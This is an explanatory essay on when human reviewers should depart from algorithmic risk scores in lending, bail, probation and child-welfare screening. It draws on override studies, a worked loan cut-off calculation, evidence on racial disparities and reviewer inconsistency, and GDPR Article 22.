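Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, but another 67 settled on a "medium" chance of guilt, although every witness statement went against the rating. Those 67 may have thought a compromise was safer, much like the participant in the loan experiment who lowered a forbidden rule's certainty "a little bit". In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people again judged less accurately after seeing a wrong rating.

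Judging first may also lead people to discount good advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Only a minority changed their answers. Keeping their answers may have been sensible, since the researchers had told them that the computer was right just 68% of the time.

### Numbers, labels and explanations

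The way a score is displayed can change how people interpret it. Pennsylvania's tool displayed "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. One judge pointed out that people know it is a risk tool, so the label may make them worry that the defendant is dangerous. A low-risk defendant could then look worse because of a tool meant to help judges find people who could avoid prison. Some judges would have preferred "high", "moderate" or "low", and one wanted to see the calculation.

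A written explanation can give a reviewer something to check that a score alone does not. If the repair shop's score of 20% came with the sentence "income fell by 40% last year", the reviewer would know which fact the parental leave might explain. But the sentence could also draw attention to the fall in income and make the shop seem riskier than the score alone did.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes a study of explanations that used hypothetical scenarios. Judges saw a PSA report and made a release decision, then read scenarios about the same defendant and decided again. As the title suggests, a judge may see no reason to change a decision over something that did not happen. Another drawback of asking the same judge twice is that some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

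A court could avoid this problem by giving each judge only one version of the report, chosen at random. Some would see a number, some a sentence explaining it and some both. If the number and the sentence conveyed the same risk, any difference in the judges' decisions would come from how the report presented it.

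## When departing from the score improves accuracy

Whether a reviewer is right to ignore a score or copy it depends on how good the score is and what else the reviewer knows. For a loan, simple arithmetic shows how strong a reason the reviewer needs to ignore the score.

### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose a bank gains an amount *g* when a borrower repays and loses an amount *L* when a borrower defaults. If the chance of default is *p*, its average profit per loan is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. That profit is positive when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), so a bank that wants to make money should lend below that point and refuse above it.

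If the bank gains 15 when a loan of 100 is repaid and loses 85 when the borrower defaults, the cut-off is 15/(15 + 85), or 15%, which is the limit in the repair shop example. With a 20% chance of default, the bank would gain 15 in four cases out of five and lose 85 in the fifth, for an average loss of 5. A bank that gained 25 or lost 75 would have a cut-off of 25% and would approve the loan.

Refusing a good borrower costs the first bank 15, while approving a defaulter costs it 85. Approving loans against the score therefore benefits the bank only if more than 85% of those borrowers repay. If 80% repay, most of the officer's decisions will look successful, but the bank will lose money.

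A court could use the same formula if it could put numbers on the harm of jailing someone needlessly and the harm of a crime by someone it released. People disagree about those numbers, so two judges can agree about a defendant's risk and still make different decisions.

### What a new fact is worth

Among past borrowers like the repair shop's owner, 20 defaulted for every 80 who repaid, so the odds of default were 0.25. To account for a new fact, the reviewer multiplies these odds by the fact's frequency among defaulters divided by its frequency among those who repaid.

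Suppose 10% of the defaulters had lost income because of parental leave, compared with 20% of the people who repaid. This halves the odds of default to 0.125, a chance of about 11%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100 borrowers, two of the 20 defaulters and 16 of the 80 others had taken leave, so two of the 18 who had taken leave defaulted, or 11%. This is below the cut-off, so approving the loan is right, and the bank would gain almost 4 on average for every 100 it lent.

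The same fact would not rescue every applicant:

| Chance of default from the score | Chance after a fact with a ratio of 0.5 | Decision at a 15% cut-off | Highest ratio that would justify approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Approve | 0.71 |
| 25% | 14% | Approve | 0.53 |
| 30% | 18% | Refuse | 0.41 |
| 40% | 25% | Refuse | 0.26 |

Near the cut-off, a moderately good reason is enough to justify departing from the score. An applicant at 40% needs a fact that is about four times as common among people who repay as among people who don't.

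If an explanation lowers the risk for people who have it, its absence must raise the risk for people who don't. Of the 82 borrowers in the example who had not taken leave, 18 defaulted, or 22%. Another applicant might have a risk score of 14% and also have lost income, but not have taken leave. If leave affects risk the same way in that group, this applicant's actual risk is about 15.5%, and the bank should refuse the loan. A reviewer who uses life context only to help people will miss such cases.

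Finding the ratio is hard. A bank could count how many past borrowers had taken parental leave, but most reviewers have to guess.

### Counting a fact twice

The ratio has to come from people with the same recorded features. Otherwise, the reviewer may count something that the score already includes.

Suppose another 24-year-old applies for a loan and the model, which uses age, estimates a 12% risk of default. The reviewer knows that young people are 1.5 times as common among defaulters as among other borrowers, and multiplies the odds by 1.5. This raises the estimate to 17%, and the reviewer refuses the loan. But the 12% already reflected the applicant's age, so the bank has lost a good loan.

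Outside facts can also overlap with one another. If the repair shop has kept its regular customers and has a full order book, a reviewer might halve the odds twice and get a risk of about 6%. But if the regular customers placed most of the orders, the order book adds little new information.

Probation officers' reasons for overriding risk scores suggest that they sometimes count the same factor twice. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision whom officers had assessed with the 15-item Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Officers could override the score by moving someone to a different risk level if they thought it was wrong. Among discretionary overrides with a recorded reason, officers most often cited a substance abuse problem (25%), and they cited criminal history in about 10%, although the tool already scores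 both.

Some of these officers may have had information that the tool lacked. For example, a form may record a drug problem but not that the person relapsed last week. The score already accounts for the recorded problem, so the relapse should change the estimate only by whatever risk it adds.

### Why reviewers see too many broken legs

Meehl's Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but he doesn't go when he has a broken leg. To lower a 90% chance to 1%, a fact has to be roughly 900 times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg may well be that informative. It is also easy to verify, and rare enough that nobody would expect a table of past Fridays to include it. The parental leave in the loan example was only twice as common among people who repaid as among people who didn't.

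Few facts are decisive enough to justify overriding a score, but almost every file contains something unusual. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants with an estimated 20% risk of default, and 20 of them have a fact that makes repayment nearly certain. A reviewer recognises 18 of these but also wrongly sees an exception in 10% of the other 980, or 98 people. The reviewer is right about 900 of the 1,000 files, yet fewer than one in six of the 116 overrides has a sound reason.

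With the gains and losses above, the 18 sound overrides earn the bank about 270 and the 98 unsound ones cost it about 490. But the reviewer may never notice the loss, because about 78 of the 98 people will repay anyway. Each repayment will seem to justify the exception, which is why Meehl wanted somebody to count the outcomes.

### Formulas against overall judgement

Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

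The difference was larger in Kuncel and colleagues' review of hiring and admissions. Predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.44 with actual performance when a formula combined the information, and 0.28 when people combined it holistically. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and holistic judgment for about 8%, so even the formula left most of the variation unexplained.

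Criminal justice research supports the same conclusion. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies covering 45,673 judgements of the risk that someone would offend. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement. In lending, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones, where a bank might most want a person's judgement.

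In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021), Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues described the nature and quality of the evidence for risk tools as unclear. The 2025 review, by many of the same researchers, addressed part of this concern, because the tools still did better after it accounted for the risk of bias in the studies. Judgement also does better with some structure. According to Palo Alto University, clinicians who follow validated guidelines do not lose accuracy by then making their own overall judgement.

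Many comparisons give the formula and the expert the same information, which is a more serious objection for anyone designing a review. This fairly tests which of them combines the information better, but it gives the expert no chance to notice a decisive fact that the formula lacks, such as a broken leg. More information may not help, though. In Grove and colleagues' review, experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview material.

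These reviews also mostly compare people with formulas, whereas a bank or court usually wants to know what happens when a person sees the score and can change it.

### Officers who changed the risk level

Researchers can evaluate overrides more easily in criminal justice than in lending. A probation officer who raises someone's risk level changes how closely the service supervises them, but the person remains free, so researchers can see whether the police arrest them again.

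Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted a new arrest within two years. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone who was arrested again had a higher risk level than someone who was not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Reason for the override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
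|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The largest loss of accuracy came from overrides under the policy on sex offences. These put nearly everyone with that kind of conviction in the highest risk level, so we can learn little from them about officers who consider someone's whole life. Discretionary overrides did less damage to accuracy but did not improve it.

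Among people with discretionary overrides, the police arrested 7.4% of those the tool had rated low risk and 20.6% of those it had rated one level higher. Officers used the overrides to move most of the low-risk people up one level. After the overrides, the arrest rate in that higher level was 7.6%, so most of the people moved up behaved as the tool had predicted.

The study by Cohen and colleagues can't rule out that officers correctly identified some risky people and then prevented some arrests by supervising them more closely. They reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates had to match, because both sets of levels describe the same people.

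Other studies find that overrides make predictions worse. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that officers in Ontario overrode a similar tool in 15.4% of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Where researchers analysed people with overrides separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593.

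Harshness can't explain all of these results. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people in Canada. Assessors changed the risk level of only 237, lowering it for 144, yet the AUC for people with overrides fell. They also found that raising and lowering the level had different results, so a service that monitors overrides should count the two separately.

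### Screeners who saw the wrong score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. For some calls, the tool read certain nonzero records as zero, so it showed screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

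Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% when it was not. The two rates would have been similar if screeners had relied only on the displayed score. When the correct score should have triggered the rule requiring a supervisor's approval to close the case, screeners were about equally likely to send the family for investigation no matter how low the displayed score was.

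Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly applied the supervisor rule, they investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families where the tool applied it.

The visits that followed suggest the screeners' suspicions were often justified. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

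Screeners could improve accuracy by departing from the score even if they were no better at prediction than the model, because they had information it lacked. They could open the county's records and see history that the tool had missed, and they knew what the caller had said. All of them had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the records without a score. Screeners trained with the tool from the first day might not check the records.

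The study also compares the screeners with the tool's corrected score, which could be wrong about the family. Some mismatches between the original and corrected scores had nothing to do with the fault. Information about a case can change after the call, for example when the county identifies a different person as the suspected abuser, and the corrected score would include the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had less effect than the missing records, but they could make the screeners look a little more perceptive than they were.

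Even so, reviewers who can check the source of a score seem more likely to catch its mistakes than the participants in the Swiss maths experiment, who saw only the information the model had used.

### The applicant who never got the loan

The county had visit findings only for the families that screeners sent for investigation, so nobody knows how many of the other families needed help. Banks have the same problem with refused applicants, so they can identify an officer's bad approvals but not the bad refusals.

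A bank can't work out whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at similar people who got loans. Suppose officers approve only those high-risk applicants whose businesses impress them, and 90% of these borrowers repay. The refused applicants may have had the same scores but worse businesses, so they might have repaid much less often. They could also have repaid at the same rate, if what impressed the officers had nothing to do with repayment.

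One solution is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. *Small individual loans and mental health* (Fernald, Hamad and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2004 trial in which a South African lender did something close to this. Loan officers divided the people they had refused into 705 clear refusals, such as suspected frauds, and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly chose 325 of the marginal applicants, whom staff were encouraged to reconsider. The other 462 stayed refused.

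The trial gave applicants with better scores a 50% chance of a second look and those with worse scores a 25% chance. To estimate how all the marginal applicants would have repaid, an analyst would have to give each chosen applicant with a worse score twice as much weight as each chosen applicant with a better score.

But the second look was only encouragement, and branch managers approved just 53% of the people who got one. The lender could therefore see how those applicants repaid their loans, but not how the other 47% would have. To find out, it would have had to let the computer make the final decision, which it thought was impractical, partly because its officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk.

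With the gains and losses in the repair shop example, randomly approving 100 loans to people with a 20% risk would lose the bank about 500 on average, or the cost of about six defaults. In return, the bank would learn whether its officers' refusals were any better than chance. Random approval can also harm borrowers. The South African loans had an annual rate of 200%, and the second look increased people's stress, although it reduced symptoms of depression among men.

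### Judges who did better than the algorithm

Cases often reach judges more or less at random, even though a court can't randomly release people it considers dangerous. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this assignment of cases to study bail decisions in a large city on the US east coast.

Their method relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose three judges see similar defendants with low risk scores. The first releases 70% of them, and 14% of those released miss court or get arrested. The second releases 80%, with a misconduct rate of 16%, and the third releases 90%, with a rate of 18%. If the pattern continues, releasing everyone would give a rate of 20%. The researchers made such estimates for many risk-score cut-offs to work out roughly what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions.

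They then compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of people. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, which may reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor predictions. With the release rate held fixed, the comparison measures only how well the judge chose whom to release.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

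These results depend on the researchers' assumption about how the pattern across judges continues, though they got similar results when they extended it in several ways. Without the random assignment of cases, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. That range allows for anything from none to all of the jailed defendants misbehaving if released.

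The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used outside information. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

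The weaker judges also put too much weight on factors that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They gave too little weight to warning signs noted by court staff, which were highly predictive. After hearing a case in which somebody had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to jail other defendants with low scores, but their decisions were no more accurate.

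The better judges more often ordered treatment for drug problems or counselling for mental illness, which may explain some of their success. If these orders helped defendants stay out of trouble, fewer of their defendants would commit misconduct even if the judges were no better at telling who was risky.

This evidence also applies better to bail than to sentencing. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a risky defendant out of mercy was violating that requirement. At sentencing, mercy could be a legitimate reason for leniency.

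Employers seem to face a similar problem. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees overall. Managers who make exceptions all the time are probably treating too many circumstances as exceptional, although a manager who makes one exception a year might have an excellent reason for it.

### Loans where discretion paid off

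Some of the better evidence for discretion comes from lending. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to businesses that let customers pay later. They randomly gave about half of 428 such lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit using their "expertise and private information".

Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations than the others but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and their customers later had better payment records and credit scores. The improvement came from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other firms, the extra discretion made no clear difference to credit risk.

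Lenders with the slider took on more risk when competing for a customer and also won more sales. They may have been pursuing a goal that the credit model did not measure. The experiment lasted only a few months. It compared more discretion with less, because the other lenders could already depart from the recommendations to some extent. In the published version, *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) still found that discretion reduced credit risk overall, with larger effects for customers without social media accounts.

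*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found less favourable results in about 18,500 loans from 2024 at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then spoke to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved.

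The officers' changes increased the estimated profit on 52% of the loans, but across all the loans they reduced it by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. A few large losses outweighed many small gains, as one would expect when a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns.

Officers' decisions were more profitable relative to the AI's recommendation when they wrote comments about the firm's suppliers and customers, the reasons for a lawsuit, or support from the applicant's family. These comments were associated with gains of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. One officer, for example, noted that an applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest. Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, were behind their colleagues on approvals, or were deciding in the half hour before dinner.

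Chen and colleagues had to guess what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. They assumed that the borrower would have repaid the same share of the loan, although the AI usually recommended a smaller loan at a higher interest rate. They also studied only approved loans, so their result leaves out any losses that officers avoided by refusing bad applicants whom the AI had recommended approving. The average loss of 0.5% is therefore uncertain.

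Loan officers may also decide more accurately if their employer encourages them to evaluate an AI's advice critically. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which such encouragement improved officers' accuracy. An officer who questions a score may still follow it, for example by refusing the repair shop a loan after checking its accounts and finding that the model was right.

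### When the model can read the notes

Some life context is missing from a risk score only because the scoring model can't process it. A language model could change that by converting an officer's notes or a caseworker's account of a family into inputs the scoring model can use.

The Chinese lender's AI already used more than 20,000 variables, with language models and image recognition for some of its analysis. The officers' comments were still associated with better results, which suggests that the interviews produced useful facts the AI lacked. But once an officer has recorded that the applicant's son will help with the interest, the next version of the model could use that comment as input and give it the same weight every time.

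Costello and colleagues' results also suggest a reviewer's advantage can disappear as information becomes easier to collect. Lenders with the slider did no better with private firms that had social media accounts. The researchers think modern credit models may already capture this kind of information.

A model that reads notes still depends on an officer asking the right question. If no officer asks why the repair shop's income fell, the notes will not mention the parental leave. Notes can also be misleading. An officer who has decided to approve a loan may write down only the facts that support it. If officers learn that certain phrases improve the score, they may use those phrases more often.

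A bank could test how much its loan officers still contribute by adapting a method that Angelova and colleagues used with judges. They built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the recorded facts, and found that the better judges outperformed it. The bank could build a similar algorithm to predict its officers' decisions, one that also uses their notes. If the officers still chose better borrowers than the algorithm did, they would be using something they had not written down.

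## Who benefits when reviewers make exceptions

A loan officer whose exceptions earn the bank money may still make them for some kinds of people more than others. The difference can be systematic, with reviewers sympathizing more with one group's circumstances than another's, as when Virginia's judges were more lenient with young defendants. Some clerks in the loan experiments kept citing protected attributes they had been told to ignore, so instructions do not always prevent this. Reviewers can also be inconsistent, so that the same file would get a different decision from another reviewer, or from the same reviewer two hours later.

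Inconsistency between reviewers can also create a difference between groups. Suppose one officer accepts 60% of explanations for a bad year and another accepts 20%, and neither considers where an applicant comes from. If every applicant is equally likely to get either officer, immigrants and other applicants both have 40% of their explanations accepted. But if 80% of immigrants get the strict officer because they live near that officer's branch, and 80% of the others get the lenient one for the same reason, the acceptance rate is 28% for immigrants and 52% for the others.

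### Screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, the child-welfare screeners' exceptions seem to have narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk and no others. They looked only at calls where screeners had a choice. Under that policy, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners, who could see the tool's scores, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points.

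The county later told the researchers that the data it had given them contained errors, and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The main result held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for the screeners.

However, the tool never made decisions alone. Before the county introduced it, screeners investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The screeners therefore stopped the tool from widening the gap, but the gap hardly changed.

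The comparison also depends on the cut-off. The tool alone would have had 58% of children investigated, more than the screeners chose, which could explain some of its larger gap. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children scored high enough that closing the case required a supervisor's approval. By this rough check, investigating only these children would have left a gap of 11.7 percentage points, still larger than the screeners' gap.

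A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If Black families have more official records than white families whose children are equally safe, the screeners were right to discount some high scores. But if more of the Black children were in danger, the screeners may have missed some of them. Accuracy figures do not settle this. In the first analysis, the tool was more accurate than the screeners (51.0% versus 46.5%), but with the new data, the screeners were more accurate than the tool (50.4% versus 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate.

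De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether poverty affects who gets an exception. In cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close, they found no apparent link between the investigation rate and the poverty of the family's neighbourhood.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers could use an algorithmic tool for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. Access to the tool reduced both harm to children and racial disparities in decisions to investigate. Workers with the tool also spent more of their discussions on topics that complemented its inputs. They may have relied on the tool for the official records and concentrated on information it lacked, though the change in discussion does not prove that this caused the better results.

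### Bail judges in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges had the opposite effect. In June 2011, a law recommended that they release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money for bail. Before then, judges could hear the risk level, but it came with no recommendation. About 90% of cases qualified for release without money bail under the law, but judges had previously granted it in only 32%.

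A court employee described the case to judges over the phone. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that judges could override the recommendation by saying just a few words, such as "flight risk". They often did. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

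In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) compared how bail decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The recommendation made lenient bail 17.5 percentage points more likely for white defendants and 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards white defendants were ten points more likely than Black defendants to receive it.

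Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the Virginia study, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. That may explain part of the gap, but Albright's results suggest that most of it came from which judge heard the case, as in the example of the two loan officers. When her analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

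In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges' average response to the recommendation was 15 points, but it was about four points weaker for every ten-point increase in the share of Black defendants a judge saw. A Black defendant was therefore more likely to come before a judge who largely ignored the new law.

Albright suggests that these judges expected more public criticism if a defendant they released committed a crime, and did not trust the recommendation to protect them. She also checked other explanations, such as judges' experience and local crime rates. The pattern stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant when she accounted for whether a county was rural. Judges in cities may have resisted the law for reasons unrelated to race, though Black defendants would have been worse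 off either way.

### Why the results differ

Lee and colleagues cite the Allegheny and Kentucky studies as evidence that expert discretion sometimes corrects a disparity and sometimes adds to it. However, the studies' headline results use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared people with a tool acting alone, while Albright compared people before and after a recommendation. Both sets of data allow both comparisons:

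| Racial gap, in percentage points | Before the change | If people had always followed the tool | What people did with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny: extra investigations of Black children | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Kentucky: extra lenient bail for white defendants | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.3 |

The contrast remains with either baseline, but it is much weaker in Allegheny if the comparison is with earlier decisions.

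The tools probably explain part of the difference. In Allegheny, following the scores would have produced a large gap, so the screeners had plenty of opportunity to reduce it. In Kentucky, the recommendation was lenient for nearly everyone, so it treated Black and white defendants almost alike. An exception to a lenient recommendation could only hurt a defendant, so the group with more exceptions was bound to do worse.

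The reviewers also worked under different conditions. The county's screeners could study a family's records and had supervisors who checked some of their decisions. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes of a phone call, and voters could remove them. Either difference could matter, but neither study tested whether it did.

### A fair tool and a biased one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a tool they know may discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. For the lending scenario, each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much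 to return.

The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both and used only age, education, income and an interview score.

In one experiment, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources were shown 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned more if the people they chose did more sums or returned more money. The researchers randomly gave each professional a generic model, a fair one or none, and told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

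Despite the warning, people with the generic model were no less likely to follow its advice than people with the fair model. Without a model, the professionals had favoured women over men. With the fair model they favoured neither, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias. This bias partly reflected where people lived, since Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones.

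Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a tool's advice and still absorb some of its bias. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount whichever model they saw.

The experiment is less informative about sympathy for someone's circumstances. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant and could not ask why an income was low, so they could not make allowances for a reason such as parental leave. Their pay also gave them a reason to accept gender as a predictor of performance, and most would have earned more by always following either model.

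*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) also reports on follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers. Participants thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, but they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. With so few participants, these views may not be typical, but they suggest that a reviewer who notices a bias may leave it alone if it seems to suit the company.

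### The wrong hour or the wrong officer

A reviewer who favors no group can still be unfair to an individual by being inconsistent. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016 on requests for easier terms from business customers who were struggling with their loans. The bank's software had already handled about 65,000 simpler requests, leaving the harder ones to the officers. Each officer decided an average of 46 requests a day, and 40% of the requests were approved.

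Before 11 a.m., a typical request had a 36.3% chance of approval. The chance was 4.2 percentage points lower between 1 p.m. and 2 p.m., recovered by mid-afternoon, then fell again after 5 p.m. to 3.8 points below the morning level. These figures adjust for the size of the loan, the company's credit rating and other recorded risks. Baer and Schnall think tired officers refused more often because refusal was the usual answer and took less effort.

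The officers would have approved an estimated 569 more requests if they had made every decision as they did before 11 a.m. About 32 more customers would then have repaid, bringing in an extra $509,023 for that month's decisions. That is almost $16,000 per extra repayment, while the median loan balance was $3,570, so a small number of large loans probably account for much of the money.

The estimate also assumes that easier terms caused the higher repayment rate among customers who got them. Officers may instead have approved customers whose better prospects didn't show in the bank's data. If so, approving more people would have helped less. The evidence for tiredness is indirect too, because the bank logged when officers registered decisions but not when they took breaks.

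Approvals differed much more between officers than between hours. One officer's odds of approving a request were almost ten times those of a colleague at the same level of seniority, after accounting for the recorded risks. If the colleague approved 40% of a set of requests, this officer would approve about 87%. Another officer's odds were less than a quarter of a same-level colleague's, so if that colleague approved 40%, this officer would approve about 13%.

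Some officers may have handled unusual kinds of request, and the study was not designed to compare officers. But senior officers generally approved more requests than junior ones. Getting a strict junior officer would have hurt a struggling business more than the time of day did.

Reviewers can also use the same information differently. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University. Advisers seem to have based about two-thirds of their interventions on facts from outside the algorithm, and their advising styles affected how students did.

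### Who can tell the story

A reviewer can excuse a bad year only after learning the reason for it. According to HIIG, a German research institute, risk analysts who review unclear loan cases can consider a sudden change in income due to parental benefits, or property that could serve as collateral. The collateral exception helps only people who own property. Parents who receive benefits can usually prove the reason for their change in income with an official letter, but somebody who closed her shop to look after her sister's children may have lost just as much income and have no document that shows why.

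Proof can also depend on other people. Kentucky's risk score at the time added two points if a defendant had no verified local address. To verify one, court staff contacted people through the defendant's mobile phone, and at least five had to confirm the address and that the defendant had lived in the area for a year. A defendant whose friends were at work and did not answer could get the same two points as someone who had arrived in Kentucky the week before.

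An advocate may be able to give a judge information that the risk score leaves out. The Kentucky manager of the Bail Project told The Intercept that her homeless clients return to court with the organisation's help, which the score did not take into account. A judge who hears this has a reason to depart from the score. A homeless defendant without such help may be harder to release safely, but may also simply lack an advocate.

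Fluency also affects how well applicants can explain their circumstances. The repair shop's owner might write a clear paragraph saying that regular customers are waiting and bookings start in May. An equally reliable owner who is still learning the language might write "baby, now work again". The reviewer could ask for more detail, but may not with 45 other files to finish that day. An officer who had known the owner for ten years would not need the explanation, but recent immigrants cannot have that advantage.

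These differences can be hard to see in the reviewer's decisions. Suppose 20 applicants in each of two groups have lost income only temporarily. In one group, 16 can prove it, and in the other, eight can. An officer who approves everyone with proof makes twice as many exceptions for the first group. An inspector who compared applicants with the same documents would find that the officer had treated them alike. Counting exceptions by group would reveal the difference, but the inspector would still need to find out how many people in each group had a good explanation they could not prove.

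## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Most laws on automated decisions require that a person be able to change the result, but they specify much less about which facts that person must weigh. A reviewer may therefore have no legal duty to consider an applicant's explanation for a bad year. One exception is a US rule for health insurers, which requires them to base decisions on the individual patient's condition.

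### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely only on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that the article applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court treats the article as a ban, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

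A company may still automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The repair shop's owner could use these rights to tell the bank about the parental leave, but Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer has to do with the information. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, is more specific. According to an older post by the UK regulator, the ICO, the EDPB wants a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" to assess the data thoroughly, including anything the applicant adds. The guidance does not bind courts, but it shows how regulators are likely to apply the law.

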